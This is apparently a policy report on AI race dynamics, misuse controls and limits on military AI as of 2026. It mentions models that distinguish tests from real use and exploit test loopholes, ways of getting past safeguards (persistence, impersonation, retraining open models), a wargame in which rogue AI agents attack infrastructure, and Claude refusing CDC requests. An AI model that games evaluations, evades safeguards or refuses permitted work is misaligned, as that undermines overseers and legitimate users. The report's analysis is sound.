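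Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage, and so favoured an aggressive response, were also more willing to risk instability between the two countries. This fits Burdette and Demelash's framework and suggests that officials who see the same intelligence reports might recommend opposite policies.

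*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario that began with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

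Before they knew this, participants disagreed about who to blame. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war that called for a strong response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, which was incompatible with the first response. They also favoured more aggressive responses because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, which gives Kreps some support. They found a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

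These exercises are better at revealing gaps in preparation than at predicting decisions, and Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Current or former senior officials filled seven of the 50 places in the Robot Insurgency sessions, other government staff filled ten, and analysts filled the rest. In one session, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. All participants played advisers to the American president, so no opposing team could surprise them or react to their threats. RAND analysts drew the main themes from written notes, not from a count of votes.

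Larger samples are possible. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. With that many people, RAND could tell half the groups that a lead in AGI would last ten years and the other half that it would last six months, then compare how many in each half recommended force.

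### How long a lead would last

A rival has less to fear from a lead that will soon disappear. The evidence suggests that a lead in software would be short and that a lead in computing power would last longer.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimate compares two sites and may not describe the countries as a whole. If the same ratio held nationally, China would need nearly four years to reach the present American level, even if it doubled its capacity every year.

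The software gap is smaller. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest public American ones, though American companies have better unreleased models. Theft could close the remaining gap. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage cites RAND experts who found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. He expects other states to follow close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running the models.

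A thief with 7 per cent of the owner's chips could run 70,000 copies of a stolen AGI for every million that the owner ran. That would probably be too few to keep up in research, but it could be enough to find many of the flaws in the thief's own networks before the owner exploited them. Hendrycks told Lawfare that nobody can assume one country will have a substantial lead over the other, which he considers a weakness of any plan to win by racing ahead.

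A state with a short lead might still attack. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state is more likely to strike to keep a monopoly, a government that expected its monopoly to last six months would have only that long to decide whether to strike. Its target would probably be the rival's computing power. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that a country like China would struggle to replace, although copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive.

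### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to prevent bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. According to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), rivals under MAIM would respond to any state's aggressive bid with preventive sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

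MAIM is attractive because it does not require trust. Each state protects itself, and one that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. It would also give a state that had fallen behind an alternative to racing recklessly or surrendering. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but according to a reply in AI Frontiers, the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defence.

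The main objection is that nobody knows at what point a rival's AI project would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a company training a model for medical research may look much like one training a model for war. Experts could not agree whether GPT-6 Astra, which anyone could examine, was AGI. A state might sabotage a harmless project, or hesitate so often that nobody believed its threats. AI Frontiers concedes that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expects attitudes to change.

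The victim of secret sabotage may also blame the wrong country. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, participants who suspected China were ready to treat an attack by runaway software as an act of war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore rejects threats of attack between great powers as a way to control AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### Demonstrated restraint

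Patell and Guest suggest that the United States should convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They call such a threat "trampling". The government could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models, or change its own procedures for using AI and going to war. It might eventually find technical ways to make trampling difficult or impossible, although these are speculative.

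Restraint can help without being completely convincing. A rival may doubt that a decisive weapon is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for conquest, and each doubt reduces the reassurance the rival needs. With the invented numbers used earlier, an attack is worthwhile only if the rival puts the chance of trampling above 62.5 per cent, so lowering its estimate from 70 to 60 per cent would make an attack no longer worthwhile. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

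The promise would matter most once the United States could dominate the world, but a penalty that would restrain the country today might seem trivial by then. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that intentions can change, because a new president may want different things and the same president may become more ambitious as victory gets closer. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign enemy and gained from it.

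The promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, even though DeepMind is part of a private firm. A government could show perfect restraint and still alarm its rivals if an AI company's chief executive talked about winning.

### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on surviving the transition to AGI rather than winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack can still respond afterward, so its owner doesn't have to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

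Their strategy is useful however AGI develops. Tougher data centres and networks would make an attack on the United States less likely to succeed. Better countermeasures would reduce what the United States stood to lose if China got AGI first, so it would have less reason to attack China. Neither benefit depends on Chinese promises or on recognising a bid for dominance in time.

But China might see the same preparations as a threat, which is the security dilemma again. A country that has protected its data centres from attack can pursue dominance with less fear of interference, and its rivals cannot be sure that it won't. Resilience also wouldn't address the corner-cutting that worries Brundage, since both sides could keep racing after strengthening their defences. If the first AGI produced a decisive weapon within months, there might not be time to build the countermeasures.

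Rideout and restraint would work well together, because promises not to trample anyone would make the stronger defences look less threatening. MAIM fits badly with Rideout because it requires each country's AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, which Rideout is meant to prevent. It also fits badly with restraint, because a government preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres will find it hard to persuade that rival that it means no harm.

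## Proposals to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading

Promises between governments would not stop a terrorist who uses a chatbot or a thief who has a copy of a model. Before a model contributes to an attack, a company has to train and release it, and a user has to gain access, get help from it, and find materials or a vulnerable target. Governments and companies have proposed measures for nearly every step, and most of these measures stop some attackers much better than others.

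### Testing before release

Developers and government institutes test a new model, often with its safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do. Testing helps the developer decide which requests to block and whether to delay the release, but it doesn't stop an attacker by itself.

A test can also miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The break-ins of 2026 showed that a badly isolated test can do harm.

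President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a review of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order does not require developers to get a license or clearance (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Thirty days is enough for knowledge tests and hacking exercises, but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

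The government did not publish the rules for this review. A coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the president to release them in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large AI companies had already read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. Some secrecy about test questions makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them, but hiding which models the rules cover is much harder to justify.

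### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public. It blocked some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

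This works best against people who give up easily or don't know how to rephrase a request. Persistence helps an attacker a great deal. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, the chance of success within ten attempts would be:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the company closed the account after two failures, the chance would be only 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, but AI companies do use this kind of measure for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Bengio and colleagues found that the share of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high.

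Filters also hinder legitimate work. A security engineer looking for a flaw to repair may ask the same question as a criminal, so a filter that checks only the question must either block both requests or allow both.

### Checks on who is asking

Companies can ask users to prove who they are and give more help to those they trust. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI relaxes some safeguards for verified defenders but still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems. Since June 2026 it has required individual users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

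These checks should deter anonymous criminals and most novices. They work less well against impostors, such as the Chinese state-sponsored group that got Claude's help in 2025 by posing as a security company. Criminals can also buy access from someone who has passed the checks. An insider such as the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins would probably have passed any identity check without lying.

### Release to defenders first

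In a staged release, a company lets selected defenders use a new model first, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic initially gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Some of them shared what they learned through Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more openly.

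The UK AI Security Institute had Mythos and GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Mythos succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. No earlier model had completed the test. With so few runs, this difference means little, so Anthropic's rival had a roughly comparable model within weeks. By 28 May Anthropic was planning to release models with similar hacking ability to all its customers, and said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The selected defenders therefore had a head start of about two months.

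The US government then issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply, days after launching them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom officials had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called this step temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

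Defenders used the early access to find thousands of flaws, but by November they had repaired only a small fraction of those listed in Anthropic's ledger. Criminals that autumn mostly used open-weight models or resold accounts, which suggests that the restrictions kept the best tools away from many of them. Nobody knows how many attacks an immediate public release would have caused.

Staged release also creates more places a model could leak from. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* says that Anthropic was investigating reported unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside vendor. The approach suits software much better than biology, because a company can fix a program in two months, but nobody could develop a vaccine and distribute it to the whole population in that time.

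### Protecting models from theft

Refusals, identity checks and staged releases all depend on the company being the only one with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the company's filters. Better security mainly stops states and organised criminals, since few others could steal a leading model or afford the machines to run it.

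Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled spy would try to leave no trace. They add that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers and that some developers have made no public security commitments. A company could make some improvements quickly, but securing its buildings and hardware supply would probably take years. Companies also lack access to governments' classified intelligence about threats.

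### Export controls on chips

Restrictions on chips target rival states. In October 2022 the United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to slow China's military modernisation. In January 2025 it issued wider rules that set quotas for many other countries and covered exports of model weights.

According to Gupta and Reddie, the Commerce Department announced within four months that it would withdraw the January framework, and in December 2025 the government approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. They argue that because the government had never defined weaponisation, it did not have to show that relaxing the rules was safe, and the debate became a negotiation about industry.

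The export controls also have gaps. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Chinese companies have also trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the rules.

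Export controls limit how many copies of an AGI China could run, so they are still useful against the danger Mitre described, in which one state runs the AI equivalent of a million expert programmers. But they do almost nothing about small targeting programs, and they don't stop a terrorist from paying to use a chatbot, since that doesn't require importing chips.

### Screening DNA orders

People who get past every control on a model still need materials. Someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence would probably have to buy DNA from a company that makes it to order. That company can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks can stop an attacker whichever model they used, including an open-weight one with no safeguards, which makes them particularly valuable against novices.

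The MIT study that Amodei cites showed that voluntary screening has been unreliable. On 29 January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. The Senate referred it to a committee. Companies would have to screen orders, verify customers and accept audits, or face fines of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would also support ways to detect customers who split a suspicious order among several suppliers.

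AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* points out that the duty to screen would apply to every company selling to American customers and inspectors would test whether the screening worked. NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, supports the bill as a way to reduce risk in the near term. The review *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) argues that the bill leaves gaps. A screening list works best on known sequences, and AI can help design unfamiliar ones.

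That is a serious weakness against a capable laboratory, but a lesser one against a beginner. Even the best model in Cai and colleagues' test would rarely have finished a protein redesign without a mistake, and an unfamiliar design might not work at all. Screening also wouldn't catch someone who stole an organism from a laboratory, as an insider could, or someone making a chemical weapon.

### Limiting the damage

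Repairing software faster can block an attack at a late stage by removing the flaw the attacker needs. It protects against all attackers, whatever AI model they use, but only after someone has found the flaw and owners have installed the update. For diseases, the nearest equivalents are early detection networks and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures would work against AI-related dangers, although many have long been used in other emergencies.

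### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download one and run it on private machines, where the developer cannot check users or monitor requests. If a model turns out to be dangerous, websites can remove their copies, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) reports that doing this to Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees, and that people published "uncensored" versions of each Llama model shortly after its release. The essay argues that releasing an AGI would be like sending America's best experts in weapons and hacking to teach in North Korea.

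Developers are trying to make open models harder to misuse. Removing dangerous material from the training data can protect a model against harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. However, this may also remove useful knowledge, and an attacker can restore some of the dangerous knowledge by training the model on harmful examples. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before publishing them, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability.

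Supporters of openness have strong arguments too. Independent researchers can examine an open model and find flaws that its maker missed. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and people in poorer countries can adapt one to their own languages. Openness also gives a few companies and governments less control over who can use the best tools. Axios reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most capable hacking models, so a small software maker that isn't chosen could be at a disadvantage.

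AI Frontiers accepts that an AGI could help defenders, but argues that the United States and its allies already have excellent experts and would lose their advantage if everyone had an AGI. This argument is more convincing for biological weapons than for software, because many of the people who maintain important programs are volunteers without a security team. It also considers only the interests of countries that are already ahead.

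Many people propose judging each model release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up. If each new open model raises the existing risk by 10 per cent, a reviewer might consider each increase acceptable, but after eight releases the risk would be about 2.1 times its starting level (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1). Reviewers therefore also need to set a limit on the total risk that successive releases may create.

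The timing of open releases affects every other control. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview could appear by spring 2027. Restrictions on closed models would then have delayed the spread of these capabilities by less than a year, and the delay helps only if people use it to repair software and prepare for disease. The benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks for most present models, but not for an early AGI that could guide a novice through making a weapon. Because such a model could not be withdrawn after publication, wrongly publishing it would be harder to correct than wrongly keeping it closed.

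### What the law requires in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, for models offered in the EU |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | No, developers volunteer for review |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Not law; would set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Not law; would require approval before release |
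| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not law; would set binding safety standards |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The AI Act covers a chatbot that might help a poisoner, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even if the EU kept an open-weight model off the European market, it could not remove copies from computers elsewhere.

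In the United States, developers are under some pressure to take part in the voluntary review, since they would have noticed that officials effectively banned two of Anthropic's models in June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Officials can act quickly under it, but because the rules are secret, a company cannot easily tell what it must do or challenge a decision as inconsistent.

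Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they agreed in December on dates for its commitments. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract.

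In September, ARI (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government set mandatory standards and to require independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The three proposals in Congress would partly meet these requests. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

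Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. This matters because a stolen or escaped model is dangerous even if nobody has released it. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The other two bills would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the others have none.

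Its main weakness is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, longer than open-weight models have recently needed to catch up with closed ones. Industry is also pressing for weaker rules. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a draft that Anthropic circulated would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

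None of these American measures could stop a developer in China from publishing a powerful model. That would take an agreement between states.

### Who should act

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) consulted more than 200 experts for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) about what civilian AI developers should do. Their paper, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, recommends that companies explain how they assess risks, help develop better tests and share good practice with one another. It also recommends that companies let vetted outsiders test models without safety restrictions, which would make it harder for a company to overlook a dangerous ability.

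Small companies told Boulanin and colleagues that misuse was rarely a top priority and that they felt poorly equipped to deal with it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was in a similar position before its MegaSyn experiment. The researchers suggest that such companies use free checklists or consult outside specialists, and that universities teach students to think about misuse in their technical classes. These measures would cost little and are worth taking, though they would not stop someone who intended harm. The researchers accept that self-governance will not be enough, and want governments to set minimum standards so that careful companies do not lose out to careless ones. They also found that the existing EU and G7 codes contain little guidance on how to test a model for particular dangers.

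Experts in a larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), took a similar view of who is responsible. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. For most of the risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. They thought ordinary users and the public were the most vulnerable but could do much less about the risks.

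The experts put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 per cent if nobody took further precautions, and at 12 per cent if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues left the precautions vague, and different experts may have imagined different ones, so the figures do not measure how well any particular precaution works. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from the concentration of power at 18 per cent without further precautions, which supports the worry that strict control of AI could create a danger of its own.

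They assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply chips, data and computing power. This is surprising because chip sellers and cloud providers may be the first to notice when an unknown customer acquires enough computing power to run thousands of copies of a stolen model.

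## Proposals to limit military use by rules and treaties

Most laws on AI developers do not restrict how armed forces use a model once they have it. Limits on military use come from governments' own rules, suppliers' contracts and agreements between states. Few of these limits are binding, and the binding ones mostly concern weapons, whereas armed forces mainly use general-purpose models to advise people.

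### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Potential impact of artificial intelligence on the emerging world order* points out that this definition includes weapons an operator can override and seems to require human control only at activation. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review most new systems before the military develops or fields them.

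The directive would cover a weapon in which a general-purpose model chose and attacked targets. It does not cover a model that gives an officer a ranked list of targets, as Claude did in the war with Iran, or the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. It also excludes cyber operations, where agents come closest to acting alone.

China's definition is much narrower. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks limited the term to lethal weapons that work without any human involvement, that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that learn by themselves. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban without giving up much.

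States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Many favour a treaty that would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, such as those that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and regulate the rest. The talks work by consensus, so any state can block a result. The General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 it voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and the expert group in Geneva was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in December 2024. A treaty that covered only weapons would have the same gap as the American directive.

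In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary declaration on responsible military use of AI. It covers military AI in general, including models that analyse intelligence. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

Pledges on nuclear launch apply to any kind of AI. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends their promise to AI that only advises a leader. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that people should keep control of the decision itself. Russia joined neither pledge, and neither provides for inspections.

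### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's contract can directly limit how general-purpose models are used, and in 2026 one led to a court case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the defence department used a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat these terms as a security risk. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

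That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told its executives that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the limits.

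Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. The company also said that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

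The Pentagon held that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception, an arrangement few commanders would accept during a battle.

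Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was on the department's systems. The department also tested each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the formal designation, writing, "I think we are very close here."

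The worry about reliability had some basis, though. Anthropic also shapes its models' behaviour through training, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths before anyone fixed it.

A month later another court ruled the opposite way under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that two of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington thought the department had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly and honestly enforces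 limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law was written for.

The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider bans was still in effect after the appeals court's decision. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the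 full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

### Should a supplier set the limits?

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that an army cannot plan around a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Another objection to such control is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

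These objections are weaker when a company says its model is too unreliable to choose whom to kill, much as a helicopter maker might say an aircraft is unsafe in a sandstorm. The company knows the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and it can lift the limit when the product improves. The objections are stronger when a company refuses to let the government use AI to watch its own citizens, because legislators and courts should decide whether that is allowed. Until they do, however, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks available.

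It is a weak check, however. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

A supplier should be free to refuse a sale and to say what its product cannot safely do, and a government should be free to buy from someone else. But a limit on military use will last only if it applies to every supplier and someone with access to the military's systems can check that officers respect it.

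*Global, selective, or both* cites a US national security commission that argued the country could not give up autonomous weapons by itself while its enemies kept developing them. An agreement could remove that excuse if each side could check whether the other was complying.

### Why inspection is hard

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Outsiders cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection would expose much more than the activity a treaty limits.

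Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks, aircraft or civilian industry. A country that had to prove its model for planning deliveries was not also being used to plan air strikes might have to show inspectors the code, the training data and how officials used the model. A rival could learn trade secrets and military weaknesses from all of these. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

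Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example of the kind of test that AI inspectors lack. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. The test was objective and caused little disruption, and both sides could accept it.

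There is no comparable instrument for a model. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside models, but Fujimoto and Benz say these cannot yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A model that passed inspection could also be given new instructions or replaced with a new copy the next day. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal AI arms control, and suggest that governments begin by being voluntarily open about their military research. Political conditions are now poor even for nuclear treaties. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

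### A cartel to make military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe think governments can change how easy it is to tell military technology from civilian technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles in much the same way as space rockets. By the 1970s the two were easy to tell apart, because both countries had put their missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept launching liquid-fuelled rockets from above ground.

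Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on features that every military AI system must have. Each system might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or a separate network, and keep a record that lets an auditor follow its reasoning. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted these rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports. The rules would make a military build-up easier to see without capping anyone's forces. States would then have less reason to suspect a hidden build-up and could later negotiate limits on particular weapons.

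Companies would need a reason to join. Vaynman and Volpe point out that governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from companies that don't join. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if they were excluded from regulated markets. An AI company might join for the same reason, although Anthropic accepted the loss of government business rather than change its terms.

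A mark identifies a military system only if its owner follows the rules. An inspector who finds a mark knows that the system is military, but an unmarked system might be civilian or might be a military system whose owner is cheating. To find out, inspectors would have to look inside civilian systems, which is the problem the cartel is meant to avoid.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if cheating brought a small advantage and other members could catch up quickly. Suppose that cooperation is worth 100 to a state over ten years, and that it loses all of this if it cheats. These numbers are invented. Cheating pays once the secret advantage lasts longer than:

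- Advantage worth 30 a year: 100 / 30 ≈ 3.3 years
- Advantage worth 120 a year: 100 / 120 ≈ 0.8 years, or ten months

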